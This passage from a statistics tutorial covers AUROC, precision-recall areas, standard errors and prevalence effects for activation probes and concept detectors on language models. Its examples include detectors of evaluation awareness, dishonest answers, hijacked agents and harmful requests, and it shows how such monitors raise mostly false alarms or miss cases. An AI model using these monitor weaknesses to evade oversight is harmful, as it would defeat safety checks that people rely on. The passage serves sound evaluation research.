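Neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations, so testing 80 layers gives fewer than 80 independent chances of a high score by luck, and picking the best layer usually inflates the score less than the table suggests. To measure the inflation directly, the researcher can shuffle the labels repeatedly, redo the whole selection each time, and record the best AUROC. The best score with the real labels should be higher than most of these.

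In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-means probes to tell test prompts from real-use prompts. For each of six training datasets, they computed a probe at every one of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They then kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, and reported AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.829 on that same part. Choosing the best layer this way probably explains only a little of the higher scores, but the best of 80 useless probes could reach 0.642 on a small test set.

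Choosing the sign, the layer and the latent on validation data, like any other setting, avoids this problem. Donnelly and colleagues chose their layers this way, using reasoning traces from the original model on eight other benchmarks. As a result, some published scores are below 0.5. One of their ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.335 across four benchmarks at the first token of the prompt. Reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC would have turned this into 0.665, slightly above the 0.661 of the probe they singled out as the best, which they read just before the reasoning.

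If a method's best variant has to be selected on the test data, the baseline's best variant should be selected the same way. Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 ways of reading an answer from the activation oracle, and the best had a median AUROC of 0.632. Without the oracle's extra training, the same readout scored 0.362, an apparent gain of 0.27 from the training. But the untrained version scored 0.580 with its own best readout, which reduces the gain to about 0.05.

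### Random directions as a baseline

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but the scores from a random direction in activation space aren't random. Activations reflect a text's length, format, language and subject, so these scores depend on some mixture of those properties. If the positives happen to be longer than the negatives, many random directions will separate them, some with an AUROC above 0.5 and some with an AUROC below it.

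Donnelly and colleagues measured this with 12 neutral directions, which went through the same layer selection as the probes. Just before the reasoning, where the 0.661 probe did best, the neutral directions had a mean of 0.523 and a 95th percentile of 0.692 (both medians across the four benchmarks). A few directions with no intended connection to evaluation therefore did better than the best probe. Sampling error can't explain this, because the benchmarks contain thousands of prompts and the standard errors are about 0.03 or less. The best probe's 0.794 on WildChat, with an interval of 0.763 to 0.826, is certainly different from 0.5, but this alone doesn't show that the probe detects evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues reasonably conclude that none of their methods detects it reliably.

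The average AUROC over random directions can be a misleading baseline, since it is close to 0.5 even when individual directions' scores vary widely. The upper end of their distribution is more informative. Nguyen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.517 for random directions, against 0.816 for the probe they chose for their main experiments. They matched the random directions to the probe's statistics and used the same layer, but they did not separately choose the best of the 80 layers for the random directions.

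Nguyen and colleagues also tried two baselines that ignore activations. Ranking the prompts by length gave 0.584, and ranking them by their number of special characters gave 0.598. The probe scored much higher, at 0.816, which they take as evidence that it has learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than spurious correlations. The comparison doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it rules out only two shortcuts. Benchmark questions also differ from real requests in vocabulary and layout, and a classifier trained on the words might have come much closer to the probe's score.

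### AxBench and the text-only baseline

Wu and colleagues did include a baseline trained on words, and it changes how their results look. AXBENCH tests detectors at four sites, which are two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, both small language models from Google. At each site there are 500 concepts, taken from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents. Each concept comes with 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts, including the hard negatives described earlier. These are the mean AUROCs over all concepts:

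| Method | How it scores a text | Mean AUROC | Range over the four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Difference between the class averages | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 |
| Linear probe | Direction trained on labelled activations | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.869–0.966 |
| Prompting | A language model reads the text and rates the concept 0, 1 or 2 | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 |
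| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen on training labels | Activation of one latent | 0.917 | 0.907–0.924 |
| Bag-of-words | Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 |
| Supervised steering vector | Direction trained to make the model write about the concept | 0.912 | 0.854–0.950 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Main axis of the differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.572–0.809 |
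| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by description | Activation of one latent | 0.695 | 0.631–0.755 |
| Principal component analysis | Main axis of variation among the positives | 0.652 | 0.559–0.714 |
| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity of a trained classifier, averaged along a path | 0.426 | 0.375–0.508 |
| Input × gradients | Sensitivity of a trained classifier | 0.246 | 0.193–0.330 |

For a single concept, the standard error at chance is about 0.07. Averaging over 500 concepts would reduce it to 0.003 if the concepts were independent. They are not fully independent because they share their ordinary negatives, but a mean of 0.246 is still far too low to be noise.

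The two gradient methods train a classifier to recognize the concept and score each token by how strongly the classifier's output responds to small changes in that token's activations. They add up absolute values, so a token that counts in favour of the concept and one that counts against it can get the same score. Wu and colleagues list both methods among the poor performers, but reversing the sign of input × gradients for every concept would give a mean AUROC of 0.754, which is better than the latent chosen by its description. That correction would have been legitimate if the ranking had also been backwards in the training texts.

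Difference-in-means scores 0.942, but bag-of-words scores 0.914 without using activations, which makes it a more useful baseline than 0.5. Difference-in-means ranks 5.8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 8.6% for bag-of-words. Activations do help, but counting words is enough to achieve most of the improvement over 0.5.

Wu and colleagues say that bag-of-words exploits statistical biases in text written by language models, and the way they built the dataset suggests what some of these biases are. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives, so any difference in style between the two predicts the label. Genre also helps predict it, because the positives answer instructions from the concept's own genre. If the concept belongs to code, only about 15% of the ordinary negatives answer instructions from that genre. A detector that recognizes only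 code would then have a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, which gives an AUROC of about 0.925 against those negatives.

A text-only baseline is often the right comparison for a concept detector. An AUROC above 0.5 shows that the scores have some connection with the labels, which is expected when someone wrote the texts to be about the concept. Researchers usually want to know whether reading the activations adds anything to reading the text, so they can compare the detector's AUROC with that of a text classifier trained on the same examples and scored on the same test set. Prompting is a second baseline and is harder to beat, since it needs no training examples and its AUROC came within 0.013 of difference-in-means despite having only three possible scores.

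Later work on the same benchmark supports the point. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) divides activation space into regions around activations the model produced, and scores a text by how close its tokens come to one region. For each concept, Rumbelow uses the region with the highest AUROC on the 144 training texts. Even if none of the 5,796 regions were related to the concept, the best one could reach an AUROC of nearly 0.7 on those texts by chance. Separate test texts remove that advantage, and on them the mean AUROC at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B was 0.937.

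Rumbelow emphasizes the method's lead over the best sparse autoencoder latent, which scored 0.911, but bag-of-words scored 0.931 at this site. The paper reports ten versions of the method, combining five partition sizes with two ways of representing a region, and only the best version beats bag-of-words. It leads by 0.006, but its score drops by 0.007 with the next finer partition and by 0.022 with the next coarser one, so the lead is weak evidence that the method is better.

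In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested detectors for ten concepts at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They scored each detector twice, once against all negatives and once against only the hard negatives. Their own method, HARP, takes a difference of means over 25 pairs of contrasting sentences that a language model writes for each concept.

| Detector | All negatives | Hard negatives only |
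|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.704 | 0.693 |

With all negatives included, HARP and the oracle score almost the same. The oracle's score drops by 0.12 when only the hard negatives remain, and Balasubramanian and Feizi infer that the oracle relies partly on surface cues. Style may be one of these cues, because in AXBENCH the same model writes the positives and the hard negatives.

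However, the hard-negative scores are based on very little data. Each concept has 36 positives but only two to eight hard negatives, with 48 hard negatives across all concepts. For a concept with two hard negatives, the standard error of a chance-level score is 0.21. The comparison also has no text-only baseline. A bag-of-words baseline scored 0.912 on Wu and colleagues' 500 concepts at the same layer, but that is only a rough guide to its score here because the concepts are different.

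### When 0.5 hides a separation

*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) describes AUROC as a measure of departure from the hypothesis that both classes have the same distribution of scores. If the true AUROC differs from 0.5, the distributions must differ, but two very different distributions can also have an AUROC of 0.5.

Suppose the positives score −3, −2, 2 and 3, and the negatives −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Two positives outscore every negative and two outscore none, so the detector ranks 8 of the 16 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.5. But replacing each score with its absolute value separates the classes perfectly and gives an AUROC of 1. This could easily happen with a real detector if its direction runs from negative to positive sentiment and the concept is "strong emotion", because furious and delighted reviews will lie at opposite ends, with the neutral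 ones in between.

Collecting more data doesn't help here. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) explains that, given enough data, the rank test can detect any departure of the true AUROC from 0.5, but the sentiment case has none. The usual standard error is also wrong here because it assumes that the two distributions are the same. If every positive is equally likely to be above all the negatives or below all of them, AUROC is the share of positives that land above, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 36 positives, its standard error is 0.083, compared with 0.069 from the usual formula.

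An average across concepts can hide separation in the same way. A detector that scores 0.9 on half of the concepts and 0.1 on the other half has a mean of 0.5, the same as one that scores 0.5 on every concept. The mean of 0.508 for integrated gradients at one AXBENCH site could come from either pattern or something in between.

Even a true AUROC of 0.5 for every concept applies only to one direction, at one layer, with one pooling rule. The information may lie in a different direction, or be spread over several so that no single direction captures it. In the study by Donnelly and colleagues, the TH-16 probe was useless on WildChat at the token just before the reasoning, but another probe there scored 0.794. Before concluding that a concept is missing from the activations, a researcher should at least plot the scores of both classes and try a nonlinear classifier, with its settings chosen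 on validation data.

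## What happens to AUROC when the concept is rare?

Many concepts that researchers most want to monitor are rare in ordinary use. For example, perhaps one request in a thousand asks for help with a crime. At that prevalence, the expected AUROC can stay the same while its estimate gets much noisier. A detector with a high AUROC can also still raise mostly false alarms. People who argue over whether AUROC is misleading on imbalanced data often confuse these effects.

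### The expected value

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three detectors of different quality on test sets of 10,000 inputs, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for every positive. They ran each combination of detector and ratio 1,000 times. For each detector, the median AUROC was the same at all three ratios.

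The simulation shows that imbalance doesn't inflate AUROC. They ran it because many researchers believe that it does, a belief they trace to an aside by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. Davis and Goadrich were worried about large numbers of false positives that barely raise the false-positive rate. The precision calculation below shows that this worry is justified.

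The simulation meets the condition described earlier because each class keeps the same score distribution at every ratio. Outside a simulation, whatever changes the prevalence may also change the distributions, as Webb and Ting (2005) warned in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that this depends on whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. An infection causes its symptoms, so an epidemic produces more patients with the same symptoms as before, and the ROC curve stays the same. If the features determine the class instead, prevalence usually changes because the features have changed, and the curve changes too.

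Concepts are often defined by features. Suppose a passage is positive if it is about crime and also asks for help, and a detector responds only to crime. It flags every positive, so its AUROC depends only on how many of the negatives are about crime:

| Passages | Prevalence | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% about crime, 50% ask for help | 25% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 50% about crime, 10% ask for help | 5% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
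| 10% about crime, 50% ask for help | 5% | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The table assumes that the two features are independent. The concept is equally rare in the last two rows, but AUROC drops in one and rises in the other.

Fawcett and Flach concede that a shifting mix of subclasses also causes problems. Their example is mobile phone fraud, where legitimate users include businesses, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies. AUROC is a weighted average over such subclasses. If a detector scores 0.99 on blatant harmful requests and 0.80 on disguised ones, an even mix gives about 0.90. An input filter that removes most blatant requests makes harmful requests rarer, and if 90% of the rest are disguised, AUROC falls to 0.82. Reporting AUROC separately for each subclass lets readers recompute the average for their own mix.

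### The standard error

The rarer class mostly determines how noisy an AUROC is. The formula given earlier for the standard error applies only to useless detectors. For a detector with a true AUROC of A, m positives and n negatives, Hanley and McNeil give

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) ).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both depend on the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations

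Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

For A = 0.9, Q₁ − A² is 0.0082 and Q₂ − A² is 0.0426. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the sum in the square brackets is 0.09 + 4.08 + 21.27 = 25.4. Dividing by 250,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.010. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the sum is 42.3 and the divisor is 9,900, so the standard error is 0.065.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at AUROC 0.9 |
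|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 99,990 | 0.065 |

The last three rows are nearly identical because, once the negatives far outnumber the positives, the formula reduces to roughly √((Q₂ − A²)/m), which doesn't contain n.

The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume exponential score distributions. At an AUROC of 0.9, this makes the positive scores nine times as spread out as the negative scores. The choice of distribution matters more when positives are rare. With equal classes, normal distributions with equal spreads give a standard error of 0.0095 instead of 0.0101, which is roughly consistent with Hanley and McNeil's finding that the choice hardly matters. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the normal distributions give 0.048 instead of 0.065. The formula is therefore best for planning, and an interval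 for a finished experiment should be computed from the scores themselves.

### DeLong and bootstrap intervals

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, avoid assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Their method gives each positive a number, the share of negatives that it outscores, and each negative a number, the share of positives that outscore it. Ties count as half. AUROC is the average of either list, and its squared standard error is

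SE² = (variance of the positives' shares)/m + (variance of the negatives' shares)/n.

In the ten-input example from earlier, the four positives outscore fractions of the negatives equal to 1, 1, 0.83 and 0.42, which have a variance of 0.076. The fractions of positives that outscore each of the six negatives have a variance of 0.036. The squared standard error is 0.076/4 + 0.036/6 = 0.025, so the standard error is 0.16. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC of 0.81, runs from 0.50 to 1.12.

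An AUROC of 1.12 is impossible, but intervals often extend above 1 when positives are few and the AUROC is high. The standard fix is to compute the interval for ln(A/(1 − A)), whose standard error is SE/(A(1 − A)), and convert the endpoints back to AUROCs. For the ten inputs, this gives 0.36 to 0.97. For an AUROC of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.065, it gives 0.68 to 0.97 instead of 0.77 to 1.03. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* compared several intervals in simulations, found that the transformed one performs well on unbalanced samples, and recommends against the untransformed one.

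DeLong's method can also compare two detectors on the same test set. The same inputs are usually hard for both detectors, so the errors in their AUROCs partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.065 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.041. With separate test sets, it would be 0.092. The method estimates this correlation from the two detectors' lists of shares.

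The bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, computes AUROC, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With 3 positives among 1,000 inputs, about 5% of unrestricted resamples would contain no positives, and AUROC would be undefined. The *pROC* software package (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) avoids this by default, because it draws positives and negatives separately so that every resample has the original number of each. It draws 2,000 resamples by default, which Robin and colleagues consider enough for one significant digit of the interval's ends, and they suggest 10,000 for two.

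Neither method can make up for having few positives. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the Hanley–McNeil and DeLong standard errors on 40 real datasets and found close agreement. The two datasets where they differed most had only 8 and 16 positives. The paper suggests that the Hanley–McNeil formula may be safer in such cases, because DeLong's method has to estimate a variance from so few numbers. Bootstrap intervals have a similar weakness. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated data with 10% positives and 30 to 100 inputs, and nominal 95% intervals rarely contained the true value even 90% of the time. That result is for F1, which combines precision and recall, but *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) also found, in a much larger study of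 classification metrics, that such failures are associated with class imbalance.

Both methods of estimating the error are most misleading when the AUROC is perfect. If all 10 positives outscore all 990 negatives, every resample has an AUROC of 1, and both give an estimated error of zero. But this result is still compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 26% of all positives scoring below the highest of those negatives.

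When positives are related, the confidence interval is too narrow unless the bootstrap resamples whole groups of related items. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* confirmed this in simulations, where the ordinary bootstrap was valid only when items from the same source were barely more alike than items from different sources.

### How many positives to collect

Researchers can run the Hanley–McNeil formula backwards before collecting any data. When negatives are plentiful, the number of positives needed for a standard error of s is about

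m = A²(1 − A) / ((1 + A)s²).

A 95% interval of about ±0.05 requires a standard error s of 0.0255, which takes about 110 positives if the expected AUROC is 0.80, 66 if it is 0.90, and 36 if it is 0.95. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many positives. At 1% prevalence, a researcher would have to label about 6,600 randomly chosen inputs to find 66 positives, which is why most test sets don't rely on random sampling to get their positives.

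Comparing two detectors takes more examples than evaluating one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that 176 positives and 176 negatives per detector give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. They assume a separate test set for each detector, so fewer examples should be enough when both detectors score the same inputs.

### A high AUROC with mostly false alarms

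Suppose a researcher has collected plenty of positives and knows that the true AUROC is 0.95. How many of the detector's alarms will be correct? The answer follows from recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

Assume again that both classes' scores follow bell curves with equal spreads. An AUROC of 0.95 puts the means d = √2 × 1.645 = 2.33 standard deviations apart. A false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean, which is exactly the positives' mean. Half of the positives score above it, so recall is 50%. In 100,000 inputs, the detector would then produce:

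| Prevalence | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25,000 of 50,000 | 500 of 50,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 500 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 50 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 5% |

The detector, the threshold and the AUROC are the same in every row. At 0.1% prevalence, a reviewer would read about 20 false alarms for every real case, and the detector would still miss half of the real cases.

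Writing the relationship with odds makes it easier to see what would help:

precision / (1 − precision) = (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × (recall / false-positive rate).

Here the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate is 50. For half of the alarms to be correct at 0.1% prevalence, the ratio would have to be 999. Raising the detector's threshold can achieve this, but recall then drops to about 7%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, even perfect recall would give a precision of only 9%.

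Real detectors behave much as the bell-curve model predicts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for attacks that take over AI agents. At a prevalence of 2%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and its threshold set for 80% recall had a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Another, with an AUROC of 0.936, had a precision of 0.238 and a recall of 0.682. The model predicts precisions of 0.07 and 0.23 from these AUROCs and recalls.

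The bell-curve approximation is less accurate for an activation monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which had an AUROC of 0.942 on 762 held-out requests. Its threshold was meant to keep the false-positive rate below 5%. In the test, it flagged 1.8% of negatives and 71% of positives, while the bell curves would predict a recall of only 55% at that false-positive rate. Even so, its precision would be about 28% at 1% prevalence and 4% at 0.1%. The monitor also missed the study's target of at least 80% recall.

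A detector's precision depends on how common the concept is, so a value measured on one dataset can be far off for another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose precision averaged 0.955 across two pools of data in which 100% and 82% of the items were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 0.183, close to the formula's prediction of 0.177.

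### Rare in training, rare in testing

Imbalance in the training data, unlike imbalance in the test data, can change the detector itself. A logistic probe trained on few positives gives lower probabilities for every example, but that shift comes from the added constant, which doesn't affect AUROC. A poorly estimated direction w does lower AUROC. In difference-in-means, for example, the noise in w has a variance proportional to 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are now the numbers of training examples in each class. With 5 positives and 5 negatives, the sum is 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about 0.2, and adding more can't bring it below 0.2.

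*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder latents would help a researcher who already had five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. One experiment varied the share of positives in the training and test data together, from 5% to 95%. For each dataset and share, the procedure picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. Adding the latent-based probes to the available methods did not meaningfully improve the average test AUROC at any share of positives.

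The procedure chose latent-based probes more often when the classes were very unequal, and noise in the validation scores may be part of the reason. If 5% of 1,024 training inputs are positive and a fifth of the inputs are set aside for validation, only about 10 positives remain for choosing between methods, and the standard error at an AUROC of 0.9 is again about 0.07. Test scores are noisy too. The test sets average 1,945 inputs, but the smallest have about 100, which means 5 positives at the same 5% rate. Averaging over 113 datasets removes much of this noise, so the overall finding is more trustworthy than the result for any one dataset. However, the finding concerns only AUROC, and the methods could rank differently at a strict threshold.

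A share of 5% is also far from the situation that worries safety researchers, who may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour and a few of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positives. One task was to recognize spam among the Enron emails, with 1,750 negatives. The other was to recognize dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes, with 340 negatives. They compared these probes with ones trained on equally few negatives, and tested all of them on balanced data. The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC:

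| Task | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Enron probes tested on text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Enron probes tested on text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

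Extra negatives clearly helped when positives were very scarce and the test emails came from the same source as the training emails. With 50 or more positives, AUROC hardly changed. This fits the difference-in-means calculation, since halving the noise matters most when there is a lot of it. On text messages, a kind of spam the probes had never seen, extra negatives slightly raised AUROC for the smallest training sets but lowered recall at the strict threshold. The loss of recall matters more for a rare-event monitor, because it operates at a strict threshold.

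Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Multiplying the number of positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

The word "reliable" in the title is too strong. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, and the gains didn't carry over to text messages. A false-positive rate of 1% is also too high for detecting the very rare misbehaviour that motivates the study. If recall at that rate rose by 0.093, from 0.50 to 0.593, precision at 0.1% prevalence would rise only from 4.8% to 5.6%.

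### What a balanced test set preserves and hides

Tyagi and Heimersheim balanced their test data so that the imbalance in training wouldn't distort the results. Balancing a test set by discarding negatives at random preserves the expected values of AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate, because each of these treats the two classes separately. For a fixed number of labels, balanced classes also give a more precise estimate of AUROC. With 1,000 labelled inputs and an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error is 0.010 for 500 of each class, compared with 0.065 for 10 positives and 990 negatives.

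Precision on the balanced set is a poor guide to precision in use. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated citations, points out that a benchmark can still show which tool will be more precise, because the tool with the higher ratio of recall to false-positive rate has the higher precision at every prevalence. This is correct as long as the thresholds and the mix within each class stay the same. But the ratio is easy to overlook when all the precisions on a test set look high. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images flagged real images 9.4 times as often as a single detector did. At 1% prevalence, the ensemble's precision would be 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the single detector.

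Discarding negatives also throws away the data needed to measure a low false-positive rate. With 500 negatives, a measured rate of 1% is 5 false positives, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. For a detector with 50% recall at 1% prevalence, precision could then be anywhere from 18% to 61%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false positives among 500 negatives is only 0.5, too few to measure the rate. It makes sense to keep every negative for choosing the threshold, even when collecting extra positives to estimate AUROC.

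An evaluator can calculate precision at the prevalence expected in use by putting that prevalence into the formula as a weight, without deleting any examples. An earlier version of *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* simulated a 2% attack rate by deleting positives. For one detector, this made the interval 2.46 times as wide as weighting did. In an additional AXBENCH test, Wu and colleagues instead added 3,600 negatives, which lowered the share of positives to about 1%. The ranking of methods by F1 changed little.

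Weighting can correct for the number of negatives in the test set, but not for which kinds it includes. The study of hijacked agents found that precision depended as much on the mix of negatives as on prevalence. Against one pool of negatives, a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms at the threshold set for 80% recall. If that had been the only pool, the detector would have seemed ready for use at any prevalence.

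## Is the precision-recall area a better measure for rare concepts?

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) shows some failures that AUROC misses, but it isn't always the better measure for rare concepts, despite common advice. When a concept is rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can raise twenty false alarms for every real case. Many researchers therefore prefer AUPRC, which falls as false alarms increase. However, AUPRC also depends on prevalence, so its values are hard to compare between datasets.

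### Computing the area

The precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds as the ROC curve, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical one. The usual way to compute the area is called average precision. Lower the threshold through the list and, each time recall rises, multiply the rise by the precision at that threshold:

AUPRC = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ,

where Rᵢ and Pᵢ are the recall and precision at the i-th threshold. Only thresholds that catch a new positive add anything, so AUPRC is the precision at a positive's score, averaged over the positives. In the ten-input example from earlier:

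| Positive's score | Inputs flagged | Positives among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

The average is 3.25/4 = 0.8125, which happens to equal the AUROC of this example. If we replace each negative with ten copies of itself, AUROC stays the same, but the four precisions become 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/44, and AUPRC drops to 0.58.

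Tied scores need care when calculating the precision-recall area. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) point out that joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines is incorrect, although it is fine for a ROC curve. At 1% prevalence, the sparse latent that fires on 40% of positives and no negatives has one point at recall 0.4 and precision 1, and another at recall 1 and precision 0.01. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.70. But the silent inputs, which are all tied, contain 165 negatives for every positive, so precision drops sharply as soon as the detector starts flagging them. Average precision gives 0.41, and breaking the ties at random gives 0.42.

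### A chance level that moves

A detector with random scores flags, on average, the same share of positives as of negatives, so its precision roughly equals the prevalence at every threshold. Chance is therefore a horizontal line at the height of the prevalence on a precision-recall plot, as Beam (2023) notes in *Resolving power*. An AUPRC of 0.3 is far above chance when 0.1% of inputs are positive, but well below chance when half are.

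On small test sets, the chance level of average precision is somewhat higher than the prevalence, because a positive that lands near the top by luck raises the score a lot. Four positives and six negatives in random order give 0.53 on average, compared with a prevalence of 0.40. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the chance level is 0.016 and the prevalence is 0.010.

The chance level isn't the only thing that moves. The table shows one detector, with bell-curve scores of equal spread in both classes, on four datasets that differ only in prevalence:

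| Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC ÷ prevalence | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.13 | 130 | 1,000 |

The fourth column shows one attempted remedy, which Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They trained linear probes to detect incorrect tool calls (a tool call is a structured request a language model writes to run outside software). They tested 18 models on 750 tasks each and kept those that were right more than 80% of the time. Incorrect calls are the positives, so prevalence is the model's error rate, which ranged from about 9% to 16% among the models they kept. To compare probes across models, they divided each AUPRC by the error rate and interpreted the result as the detector's advantage over guessing.

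Dividing AUPRC by prevalence puts chance at 1 for every model, but the ceiling still varies because a perfect detector gets 1 divided by the prevalence. For these models the ceiling runs from about 6 to 11, and it is higher for models that make fewer errors. Yeats and colleagues found that probes worked better on models with 70 billion parameters than on models with about 8 billion, by roughly 0.06 in AUROC and 2 in normalized AUPRC. The larger models also had a lower average error rate, 11% compared with 15%. If probes on both sizes had an AUROC of 0.85 and bell-curve scores, that difference in error rates alone would raise normalized AUPRC from about 3.8 to 4.4. So the probes' advantage on larger models is probably real, since AUROC shows it too, but normalized AUPRC exaggerates it.

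Their estimates are also noisy because each model's test set (the held-out 30% of examples) has 225 tool calls, of which only 20 to 37 are errors. They acknowledge this problem for the rarer kinds of error.

A better correction is to weight every dataset to the same reference prevalence, as described earlier for precision, so that the precision-recall areas all have the same minimum and maximum possible values.

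### The case for AUPRC

Davis and Goadrich argued that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves when the classes are very unequal in size. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made a similar case to biologists, who often have to find a few true cases among many candidates. They said ROC plots can mislead because people interpret specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) in an intuitive but wrong way. When a concept is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even at a specificity of 99%, which looks nearly perfect on a ROC plot because it lies so close to the left edge.

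A precision-recall plot is easier to read correctly, but its area and AUROC can favour different detectors only when the detectors' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that one detector's curve lies on or above another's everywhere in ROC space exactly when it does so in precision-recall space, so when one curve does, both areas favour that detector.

When two detectors' curves cross, AUROC and AUPRC can disagree widely about them. Two detectors from the discussion of bell curves both had an AUROC of 0.92. In one, the positives' scores were twice as spread out as the negatives', and in the other the reverse was true. At 1% prevalence, the first has an AUPRC of 0.64 and the second 0.07. The second detector gives its highest scores mostly to negatives, so it would be useless to a team that can review only the top of the list.

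### What a corrected mistake is worth

McDermott and colleagues set out to refute the general claim that AUPRC is the better measure under class imbalance. They start from a pair of formulas. AUROC, as shown earlier, is 1 minus the average false-positive rate at the positives' scores. The matching formula for the other area is

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-positive rate / firing rate),

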